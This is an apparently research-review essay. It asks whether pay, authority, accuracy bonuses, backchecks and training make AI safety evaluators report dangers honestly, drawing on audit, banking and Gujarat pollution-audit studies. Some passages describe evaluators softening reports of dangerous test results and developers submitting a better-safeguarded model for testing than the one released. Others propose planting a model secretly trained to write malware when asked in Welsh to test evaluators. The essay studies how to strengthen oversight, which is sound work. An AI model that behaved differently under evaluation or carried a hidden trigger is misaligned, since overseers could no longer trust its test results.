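The teachers in the experiment already had their jobs, so the result doesn't show whether higher pay would attract better recruits, as it did in the Mexican hiring experiment. An AI developer that raises its current evaluators' salaries may not get any more testing, but advertising its next vacancy at a higher salary could still attract someone more skilled. The comparison is loose, because a teacher's effort in class is not much like an evaluator's search for dangerous behaviour. Still, anyone who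 expects a general pay rise to produce more thorough tests needs to explain why evaluators would respond when teachers did not.

### From bribes to softened reports

An official who takes a bribe and an evaluator who plays down a dangerous result both misuse their discretion over a decision that other people rely on. Both gain privately by doing so and may expect to get away with it. A larger salary does not by itself make either of them more likely to be caught.

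However, the people affected are less likely to notice misconduct by an AI evaluator than bribery. A truck driver knows that he has paid a bribe, and Hong Kong's commission relied on tens of thousands of complaints from people who knew or suspected something. When an evaluator describes working malware as a minor translation issue, the users it might harm don't know that anything happened. Colleagues who saw the original results are best placed to complain, but they work for the same company.

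Misconduct is also harder to prove in AI oversight. Hong Kong could convict officials for wealth they couldn't explain, because bribery leaves money behind, but a mildly worded report provides no such evidence.

The overpriced hospital supplies are a closer parallel, because a high price might mean a kickback, laziness or bad luck. Buenos Aires could make buyers more careful without knowing the cause, because it could compare what 33 hospitals had paid for the same product. A developer could similarly ask several evaluators to judge the same test results separately. An unusually mild judgement would then stand out, even if nobody could show it was dishonest. The comparison would be less informative if all the evaluators were under the same pressure to approve the launch.

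The largest difference is that an evaluator's own managers may prefer the softened report. In that respect she is more like a Venezuelan purchasing manager whose director took part in the scheme, or a Ghanaian policeman if his superiors took a share of what he collected. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang raise this last possibility but could not test it. Higher pay was not associated with less corruption in either country. The role of superiors is speculation in both cases, so the comparison is a reason for caution rather than a finding.

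Bris and colleagues cite one of the most encouraging studies, a field experiment in Burkina Faso by Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly, in which examiners who received higher wages were less likely to accept a bribe. An examiner's job resembles an evaluator's in that both judge a piece of work and report the result. But the bribe did not come from the examiner's employer, and this difference again limits how far the finding applies to evaluators.

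## Do better-paid auditors and risk officers do better work?

Auditors and risk officers resemble AI evaluators more closely than police officers do, because they check other people's work and the people they check often influence their pay. Several studies have found better results where auditors and risk officers earn more. But an organisation that takes their work seriously will probably both pay them well and listen to them, so high pay may reflect their standing rather than cause the better results.

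### Salaries in audit offices

Jeffrey Hoopes and three co-authors compared local US offices of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. They judged each office's work by how many of its clients later restated their accounts, meaning they corrected figures they had already published. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed an error or let it pass. According to CFO magazine, an early version of the study used about 13,000 visa applications to estimate salaries at 185 offices between 2004 and 2013. The average salary was $54,356 for associates, the most junior auditors, and $86,730 for managers.

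Offices that paid less had more clients that restated. In the version published in 2018, Hoopes and his co-authors compared an office a quarter of the way up the pay scale with one three quarters of the way up. The better-paying office had a misstatement rate 7.2% lower when they ranked offices by associates' pay, 6.8% lower by seniors' pay (the next rank up), and 14.3% lower by managers' pay. These percentages are relative to the average rate. If 100 of every 1,000 clients normally restated, the two offices would differ by about 7 clients per 1,000 when ranked by associates' pay and 14 when ranked by managers' pay.

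Audit quality was also lower where auditors earned less relative to colleagues in their firm's other departments, such as tax and consulting. This relative pay is a closer measure of a pay premium than salary alone.

Hoopes suggested to CFO that higher pay may attract better people. That fits the Mexican hiring experiment, but other explanations also fit the data. A well-run office may pay more and also train its staff better or give them more time. Better-paying offices also charged higher fees, which could have paid for more checking. And a restatement can occur because an auditor missed an error or because they found it and didn't report it, so the study can't separate competence from honesty.

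Another weakness is that the salaries come from applications for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. Hoopes and his co-authors argued that these salaries were a fair guide to everyone's pay because the law bars firms from paying visa holders less than domestic graduates. Bourveau, Stice and colleagues (2024), in *H-1B Visas and Wages in Accounting*, checked this against payroll records that hackers had leaked from Deloitte, one of the Big Four. They matched new hires from 2004 and 2005 by office, rank, type of work and starting date. The salaries on visa applications were about 10% lower than those of matched colleagues, probably because the law gives employers a lot of leeway in defining the going wage. Borjas (2026), in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, estimates the gap at 15.5% across industries, though other economists have criticised his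 estimate.

A uniform 10% discount would do little harm to the Big Four study, because the offices would still rank in the same order by pay. A discount that varied between offices could make the result misleading, because an office that seemed to pay badly might only have bargained hard with foreign recruits. The study also has only two to three salaries for each combination of office, year and rank, if its 13,000 applications are spread evenly over 185 offices, ten years and three ranks. The random error from such small samples usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so it is less of a worry than a discount that varies systematically between offices.

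### Outside offers

Matthew Ege, Young Hoon Kim and Dechun Wang gauged what auditors could earn elsewhere by counting job advertisements in each American metropolitan area that asked for public accounting experience. They used advertisements from the first quarter, when auditors are busiest, of each year from 2010 to 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in advertisements was associated with a 3.6–4.3% higher likelihood of a restatement, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024). The association was stronger at overworked offices, and weaker for auditors who had received a larger-than-average raise at the end of the previous year.

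This is roughly what the deterrence formula predicts, because better outside jobs shrink the pay premium and a raise restores it. Kim instead proposes that exhausted auditors who see better jobs elsewhere spend time applying for them, lose motivation or leave. If he is right, a raise keeps auditors in their jobs and focused on the work, which helps them find problems but has little effect on whether they dare to report them. The result for raises is also the study's least certain, because the researchers estimated individual salaries with a model and firms may give the largest raises to people who were already good.

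Low pay doesn't always mean weak staff. *Labor Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (2020) points out that an audit office with few local rivals may be able to keep talented people while paying them less. In AI, competition for a few specialists could instead raise salaries a great deal without improving anyone's work.

Researchers rarely see what auditors earn, but *Auditor compensation and accounting firm performance* (2025) uses confidential pay records from audit offices in China. Offices that paid more per head were more profitable and had larger market shares. But an office can also win business by being lenient, so commercial success is a poor measure of audit accuracy.

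### What a higher audit fee buys

A client that pays more for its audit may be hiring a more expensive firm or paying an ordinary firm an unusually high price. In *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, Moon, Shipman and colleagues separated the two by predicting each client's fee with a statistical model, then splitting the unexplained part into an amount the audit firm tended to charge all its clients and an amount specific to that client.

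Clients of audit firms that generally charged more had fewer misstatements in their accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's general premium was associated with a 16–26% lower chance of a material misstatement. When a firm charged one client an unusually high fee, misstatements were no less likely, and in some tests they were more likely. Those higher fees may have reflected messy accounts or hard bargaining rather than more thorough work.

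Moon and colleagues found more errors in the quarterly reports of companies with expensive auditors. Auditors do not audit these reports, so the companies seem to have been riskier to begin with. This makes the auditors' better results more convincing, because it is less likely that they arose from careful companies choosing expensive auditors.

The relationship weakened over time, and it held among small audit firms but not within the Big Four. Price differences between offices of the same firm also didn't predict quality. This seems to conflict with the salary study, in which Big Four offices that paid better charged more and had fewer restatements. Both results can be true, because a higher fee may go to the partners who own the firm instead of the staff who do the checking.

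An AI developer might therefore get a better assessment by choosing a more capable auditor, but paying its current auditor 30% more for the same job may make no difference.

Nanyang Technological University's *Restoring Trust* (2026) summarizes a study of the eight largest audit firms in the Netherlands between 2007 and 2017, a period of strong regulatory pressure. By 2017 all eight were cutting partners' pay if their audits were poor, and partners with poor records were more likely to be demoted or dismissed. The summary gives good evidence that the firms enforced their new policies, but it does not report whether their audits improved.

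### Risk officers before the 2008 crisis

A bank's chief risk officer watches for dangers across the whole business, including those created by colleagues who earn bonuses for taking risks. An in-house AI evaluator has a fairly similar job. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* examines whether American banks with stronger risk departments fared better in the financial crisis. It covers 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007.

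They built an index of each bank's risk management from six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid executives;
- the risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
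- whether the committee met more often than average.

Principal component analysis combined the six into one score, weighting them by how they varied together. The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects, because comparing different banks in a crisis doesn't control for many differences between them. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. The average fall on a bad day was 4.7%, so a stronger risk department went with a fall about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points smaller.

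The index contains little information about pay itself. Listed companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only 20.5% of the yearly records. For the rest, the researchers filled in a figure, usually just below the pay of the fifth-highest earner. They included pay as a sign of the officer's power within the bank and did not claim that a raise would reduce risk.

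Banks may also differ in how cautious they are, and a cautious bank would tend to take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority. Some evidence supports this, since banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A permanent difference in attitude can't explain everything, because the relationship held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. But a bank that has had a recent scare might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes of attitude could not fully explain their results, but they conceded that the effects of attitude and of a strong risk department are very hard to separate.

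Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime mortgages. Lenders could sell these loans to investors, so they had less reason to screen them carefully. Stronger risk departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives, and lenders where this share was larger had lower default rates.

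Both bank studies measured the risk manager's pay relative to other executives' pay. That ratio would not change if a bank raised every executive's salary by 20%, and it would rise if the bank cut the other executives' pay without giving the risk manager a raise. The studies therefore don't show what would happen if an AI developer gave its evaluators a raise while other salaries rose just as fast.

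### When the law required a risk officer

One way around the problem of cautious banks is to study banks that were required to appoint risk overseers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to make these appointments with banks that had already made them.

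Risk fell at both groups of banks after the law passed, but no more at those that had to add a committee. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no effect. Share prices at banks that had to appoint a risk officer ended up more volatile than the comparison group would suggest, by about 23% of the typical bank's volatility. That result disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009.

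Only 14 banks in the study had to add a committee and only four had to add a risk officer, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had these arrangements. It therefore had further to fall afterwards, which would make the other banks look worse by comparison.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the Cleveland researchers tested whether a bank had a risk officer, while the index mostly measured how senior that officer was. Neither study tested the effect of a raise. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have filled the post without giving its holder any power, although they are unsure how likely that is under close supervision. They also cite research by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, who found that banks made more use of risky derivatives after hiring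 a chief risk officer. Those researchers blame "moral licensing", in which other staff feel freer to take risks once somebody else is responsible for safety. The AI equivalent would be a product team that tested its model less carefully because the company had a well-paid safety department.

### Highly paid company lawyers

High pay and rank can also cause problems. A company's general counsel, its most senior in-house lawyer, is meant to keep the company within the law but also advises the executives who run it. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) counted general counsel as highly paid if they were among the company's five best-paid executives, a measure that also counted in a bank's favour in the risk index. Companies with highly paid counsel had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting, including in the money they set aside for lawsuits. Yet these lawyers also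 helped keep the accounts within accepted rules. They seemed to tolerate moderately aggressive accounting but stop anything serious enough to break securities law and threaten their own position.

This is also a correlation, and aggressive companies may simply pay their lawyers more. But it suggests that an AI evaluator who is part of the top executive team, and paid like the rest of it, might stop a launch that would clearly break the law but still go along with a vague description of a dangerous test result.

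Morse, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Executive Lawyers*, came closer to separating the effect of a lawyer's position from the effect of how she is paid. Companies that hired a lawyer into the executive team had 50% fewer compliance failures, such as insider trading and accounting violations, than similar companies that did not. They also had 32% fewer failures of broader monitoring, which covers securities fraud and lawsuits. The researchers then looked only at companies that had hired an executive lawyer, some from law firms and others from corporations. They assumed that lawyers fresh from a law firm would at first respond less to equity pay than those from corporations, because they were still used to avoiding risk and had yet to learn the business.

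Lawyers with stronger equity incentives did worse at monitoring. A one-standard-deviation increase in those incentives raised the likelihood of securities fraud by 1.3 percentage points, cancelling about a quarter of the benefit of having an executive lawyer. Compliance work did not suffer. The researchers' explanation is that lawyers must personally sign off on compliance and can be held liable for it, but can neglect general monitoring to spend time on deals and new products that raise the share price.

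The comparison rests on the assumption about law-firm recruits, which is plausible but hard to check. Morse and colleagues also accept that companies may choose equity pay because they want their lawyers to work on strategy. Still, the study is some of the better evidence that the form of pay matters once the post exists. It also suggests that developers who pay evaluators in shares should worry most about work nobody has to sign off on, such as looking for dangers outside the standard tests.

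### How to separate pay from standing

Suppose one company's evaluators are well paid and can delay a launch, another's are badly paid and can't, and the first group reports far more problems. The table gives invented figures for the share of serious problems evaluators would report plainly under each combination of pay and power to delay a launch.

| | Cannot delay a launch | Can delay a launch |
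|---|---|---|
| Ordinary salary | 50% | 70% |
| Higher salary | 52% | 80% |

A raise alone adds two percentage points, while authority alone adds 20. For people who already have authority, a raise adds ten points. Someone who compared only the two companies, at 50% and 80%, might wrongly credit the whole difference to pay. The published studies mostly compare organisations like these two, so they can't show what happens when staff have only higher pay or only authority.

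An experiment could test separately whether a raise or more authority helps evaluators find problems and whether it makes them more honest about reporting them, which data on financial restatements can't do. A developer would randomly give some evaluators a raise, others the power to delay a launch, others both, and the rest neither. Researchers would plant known problems in the models being tested, then check the test logs to see which problems each evaluator found and the evaluators' reports to see which ones they disclosed.

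Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of banks. But the experiment tested the form of pay, not the amount, and the new scheme rewarded officers for approving loans. No similar experiment seems to have tested whether a higher fixed salary makes a risk officer or auditor more willing to say no.

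To distinguish reliably between reporting rates of 70% and 80%, such an experiment would need roughly 300 planted problems in each of its four groups. With ten problems per evaluator, that means about 30 people per group, or 120 in all. The real number would be higher because one person's ten results tend to resemble each other.

The raises would also have to be private. If colleagues heard that an evaluator now earned as much as the head of product, they might take her objections more seriously, and the raise would then have changed her standing as well as her pay. Secrecy wouldn't solve this completely, because she might still take the raise as a sign that the company valued her judgement.

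The developer could test the effect on recruitment by advertising similar jobs at two salaries and then paying everyone it hired the higher one. Since they would all earn the same, any later difference between the two groups' work would come from who had applied.

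## Does it work to pay auditors for accuracy?

The best experimental evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work, who paid them and who checked their readings. The auditors became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. Pay for accuracy was only one of the changes, and studies of bonuses elsewhere suggest that it could easily have failed without the other changes.

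### The old system

From 1996, a court order required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Team members needed relevant degrees, teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

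The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300). Plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

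Engineers repeated the readings at some of these plants to check the auditors' reports. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

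### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool (some people have proposed a similar fund for AI auditors).
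- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never competed with the auditors for these plants.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

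The accuracy score was the average difference between an auditor's readings and the backchecks, across six water pollutants and three air pollutants. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading would sometimes be higher than the college's and sometimes lower. Those differences tend to cancel out in an average, so the score could detect bias such as steady under-reporting without penalising an auditor for every mismatch.

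### What the fees rewarded

Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, with 6,000 for travel and 20,000 for collecting and analysing samples. The table subtracts this 26,000 rupees from each fee.

| | Fee per audit (rupees) | Left after paying for the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, average | 24,000 | −2,000 |
| New system, first year | 45,000 | 19,000 |
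| Second year, least accurate quarter | 35,000 | 9,000 |
| Second year, next quarter | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| Second year, most accurate half | 52,500 | 26,500 |

At the average fee in the old system, an honest auditor would have lost money. The new fee covered the cost of honest work, but it didn't make honesty the most profitable choice. In the second year, an auditor that made up its readings and ended up in the bottom group kept 35,000 rupees, while one that took real measurements and reached the top group kept 26,500. The dishonest auditor kept more because the difference between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees, less than the cost of the measurements.

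These are averages, and an auditor that already took some of the samples had less extra work to pay for. Still, the figures suggest that auditors also cared about future business. An auditor made 8,500 rupees more per audit by inventing the readings, but a one-in-three chance of losing an equally well-paid audit the next year would outweigh that gain. The experiment was due to end after two years, but the regulator could also withdraw the certificate that an auditor needed for its other clients. Duflo and colleagues think that without any checks, auditors would have kept the higher fee or passed some of it back to the plants.

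### More accurate reports and less pollution

Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a fall of about 80%. Their average understatement of pollution fell by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% in backchecks.

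Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. Nor can the firms having more money, since they could have spent it on their work at either kind of plant. The researchers also compared these firms' readings with backchecks. That estimate was in the same direction but less certain, because it used far fewer readings.

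The auditors had the same degrees and equipment under both systems, but they measured more accurately when the incentives changed. Training in sampling technique would probably have done little to fix the reports they were inventing.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports only when they expected the regulator to act on them.

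The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were real, since those plants had records of breaking the rules.

### Which part made the difference

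The researchers tested the four changes only as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants in the old system showed no such jump. This timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it isn't experimental evidence, because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. When the researchers introduced the bonus, they also scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the formula worked. Learning their scores might have changed the auditors' behaviour even without the money.

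Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks help by themselves. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges began backchecking some plants in the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Audit firms that had recently had a plant backchecked then reported more accurately at old-system plants, even though those plants still chose and paid their auditors.

In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns, however, that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. A permanent system may also be harder to keep honest than a two-year experiment, because, as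 Duflo and colleagues note, backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Work that the bonus doesn't measure

The Gujarat bonus rewarded accurate pollution readings, but auditors were also supposed to inspect equipment and advise plants on how to pollute less. In a 1991 analysis, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that a person with several tasks and limited time will shift effort towards the tasks that earn a bonus. If the employer can't measure the other tasks, a larger bonus can make the person's work worse overall, and a fixed salary may be better.

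Suppose an AI evaluator has 40 hours to test a model. She spends 20 on standard tests that a colleague can rerun and 20 looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Each hour of looking has a 1% chance of finding a serious one, so she has about an 18% chance overall. Her employer then offers a bonus for results that a rerun confirms, so she moves 15 hours from the search to the standard tests. Her measured accuracy improves, but her chance of finding a serious unlisted danger falls to about 5%.

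Gujarat was a favourable case for paying auditors for accuracy, because the most important part of the audit was the pollution readings, which the colleges could check by measuring again. But an AI evaluator's most valuable work may be the hardest to score.

### How bonuses affected loan officers' judgement

The form of a bonus can also change a person's judgement of risk. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment with loan officers from Indian banks. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which of the loans it approved had gone bad. The analysis covers 14,369 decisions by 206 officers under three randomly assigned payment schemes. The last column of the table shows how likely repayment had to be for approving a loan to pay the officer more than refusing it.

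| Scheme | Approved and repaid (rupees) | Approved and defaulted | Refused | Approval pays if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild bonus | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Bonus with a penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

(These thresholds ignore the fact that most officers couldn't end a session owing money.)

The volume bonus raised approvals by about eight percentage points, from 71% under the mild bonus. An officer who cared only about money would have approved everything, so reputation or conscience evidently still held the officers back. With the penalty, officers read more of each file and were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted. Profit on each approved loan rose by $149–176, on a typical loan of about $6,400. A bonus tied to accuracy can therefore improve judgement when the outcome is clear.

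The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness. Nobody paid them for these ratings, and the researchers assured them that staff would not review the ratings. But officers on the volume bonus still gave ratings that were up to 0.16 standard deviations more favourable in the main results. They may have read less carefully and missed warning signs, or wanted to believe that the loans they approved were sound. Cole and colleagues could not tell which. Either way, a bank that relied on these ratings would have thought its loans were safer than they were.

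Delaying payment weakened the incentives. In some sessions, officers had to pay to see parts of a file. Under the penalty scheme with immediate payment, they bought about 1.2 more sections than officers on the mild bonus. That increase disappeared when the same payments came three months later. Cole and colleagues' overall estimate of the delay's effect is smaller, a 5–14% drop in effort.

Differences between people were larger than the effect of the bonus. Under the mild bonus, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while the penalty scheme raised reading by 23%. Choosing careful people may therefore matter more than refining the bonus. But the officers only screened applications, and the researchers designed the task to exclude the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, so the experiment can't show how much other work a bonus might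 have displaced.

### Profit shares at audit firms

Partners at an accounting firm share its profits, so their pay can depend on keeping clients. In *Are Audit Firms' Compensation Policies Associated with Audit Quality?*, Ernstberger, Koch and colleagues (2020) compared German firms, which have to publish how they pay their partners. Audit quality was lower at firms where more of a partner's income varied from year to year, and at firms where partners shared profits in small groups. Quality seemed most at risk at firms that did both.

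When partners share profits, each loses more from a client's departure if the group is small. If a client brings in €1 million of profit, its departure takes €200,000 from each of five equal partners but only €2,000 from each of 500. A partner in a small group therefore has more reason to accept a client's doubtful accounts, and so do the colleagues who might otherwise object.

The relationships were stronger at medium-sized firms. TUM School of Management's *Adverse Compensation Incentives for Auditors* (2020) suggests that these firms may be too large for partners to watch each other but too small to have good central controls. The harm was smaller where firms also judged each partner on measures other than profit. These correlations suggest that a bonus based on commercial success is riskier where few people check the work, but they don't prove that changing the pay formula would improve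 audits.

Penalties can also push auditors to protect themselves. Bosman studied Dutch clawbacks, which let a firm take back some of a partner's pay if an audit later proves poor. Partners mostly responded by reducing their own risk, such as by accepting fewer clients, and Bosman found little evidence that audits improved. An AI auditor facing a similar penalty might turn down the models that are hardest to assess, which could be the ones that most need a capable auditor.

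### When someone else controls the outcome

A bonus may do little if the person who earns it can't change the result. Bandiera, Best and colleagues tested this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021) with about 600 officials who bought supplies such as paper and cleaning products for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. The officials chose the sellers, but a separate government accounts office had to approve the paperwork before sellers were paid, and it could delay approval by demanding more documents.

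The researchers randomly divided the officials into four groups. One group could earn a bonus of between half a month's and two months' salary for good value. Another got more authority. Its members could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and the accounts office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A third group got both, and the last got neither. This is close to the experiment on raises and authority proposed earlier for AI evaluators, although it tested bonuses instead of raises.

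Giving officials more authority cut the prices they paid by 9%, with no detectable loss of quality. The bonus alone cut prices by 3%, which was not distinguishable from no effect. Adding the bonus to the extra authority did not reduce prices further.

The bonus cut prices by about 6% where the accounts office approved purchases promptly, but had no effect where the office left more than 48% of approvals until the last month of the financial year. Authority cut prices by up to 20% under the slowest offices and made no difference under the prompt ones. Consistent with this, time records show that officials with a bonus spent more time on purchasing only where approvals were prompt.

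Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the experiment began, and they chose the 48% threshold after seeing the data. Slow districts may also differ from prompt ones in other ways. The difference between accounts offices is therefore less certain than the overall results. It is still plausible, because a seller that expects to wait months for payment will charge more, however hard the official bargains.

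AI evaluators could be in a similar position. If a manager can hold back a report until after the launch, a bonus for accuracy won't make the report more useful. Giving the evaluator authority to send it directly to the board might help more. Evaluators with more authority would still need checking. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the Punjab experiment, recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterward. Backchecks fit this approach because they take place after the evaluator has reported and don't require prior permission.

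### What could serve as a backcheck for an AI evaluation?

The obvious way to backcheck a test score is to rerun the test on the same saved version of the model. This could expose invented results, or a report that gave only the best of several attempts. The rerun requires a complete record of the original test, including the tools and time limits, and a checker who has access to the model but does not answer to the evaluator's managers.

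Honest reruns will still differ, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt is independent, two honest runs will differ by 14 or more solved tasks about one time in 20. A bonus based on one rerun would partly reward luck. Averaging many results would help, as it did with the Gujarat pollutants.

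The checker should also test the version that customers use. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A developer could similarly submit a model with stronger safeguards than the one it later sells. An unannounced test after release would catch this.

Rerunning the tests can confirm the numbers, but not whether the evaluator described them fairly. To check the description, a second reader could read the test logs, write down the most serious finding, and only then read the evaluator's report. If the logs contained working malware in Welsh and the report mentioned only a minor translation issue, the difference would be obvious. Less clear cases would depend on the second reader's judgement, which might be biased if that reader also wanted the launch to go ahead.

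Neither check reveals a danger that the evaluator never tested for. Planted problems, as in the experiment outlined earlier, could show how often evaluators miss such dangers. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random to see whether an employee reports it. A developer could train one copy of a model to write malware when asked in Welsh, then give it to an evaluator as if it were an ordinary candidate for release. The developer would also need to include clean models and count false alarms, because otherwise an evaluator could earn the bonus by calling every model dangerous.

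Planted problems can only represent dangers that somebody has already imagined, and evaluators may learn to recognise them. They are also a noisy basis for individual bonuses. An evaluator who normally finds seven out of ten would, by luck, find at least nine about 15% of the time. It might be better to use the results to compare testing methods or whole teams.

Two teams working separately can also estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it may have found about half of all the problems, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent, but two teams with similar training will probably miss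 the same things, so the number of missed problems could be higher.

None of these methods can confirm before release that a model is safe, and what happens afterwards is only weak evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, approving it will look like the right decision 99 times out of 100. A bonus for approvals that turned out well would therefore reward almost every approval, including reckless ones. If the evaluator persuades the company not to release the model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

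A developer has no accuracy score on which to base pay for that judgement. It could still pay a bonus for test results that others can reproduce, but a large bonus would give evaluators a reason to spend less time judging whether the model is safe.

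## Does training change conduct?

A developer that can't reward good judgement with a bonus could try to teach it through training in skills or ethics. Studies of factory auditors, internal auditors, police and investment advisers suggest that both kinds of training can change what people do even if their organisation stays the same. The effects seem to last longest when the new conduct doesn't cause problems for managers.

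### Courses for factory auditors

Clothing brands and other companies hire auditors to check that their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of the audits between 2004 and 2009. It also ran its own courses, teaching skills such as interpreting national labour laws and spotting manipulated payrolls.

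Audit teams recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 0.14 more for each additional course their best-trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, which rules out permanent differences between factories as an explanation. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its best-trained people to the worst factories. But keener auditors may have taken more courses, so some of the difference may come from the person rather than the training.

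Other qualifications seemed to matter less. Teams did not record detectably more violations if they included someone with a graduate degree, or if they had more training in a particular certification standard or a brand's own programme. This fits with Gujarat, where auditors with relevant degrees had been inventing readings. The useful courses may have been those that taught auditors where factories hide things.

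Nobody rechecked the factories, so the higher count may not be more accurate, and some of the extra violations could have been trivial or mistaken. The courses may also have made auditors more willing to write down problems they would have noticed anyway.

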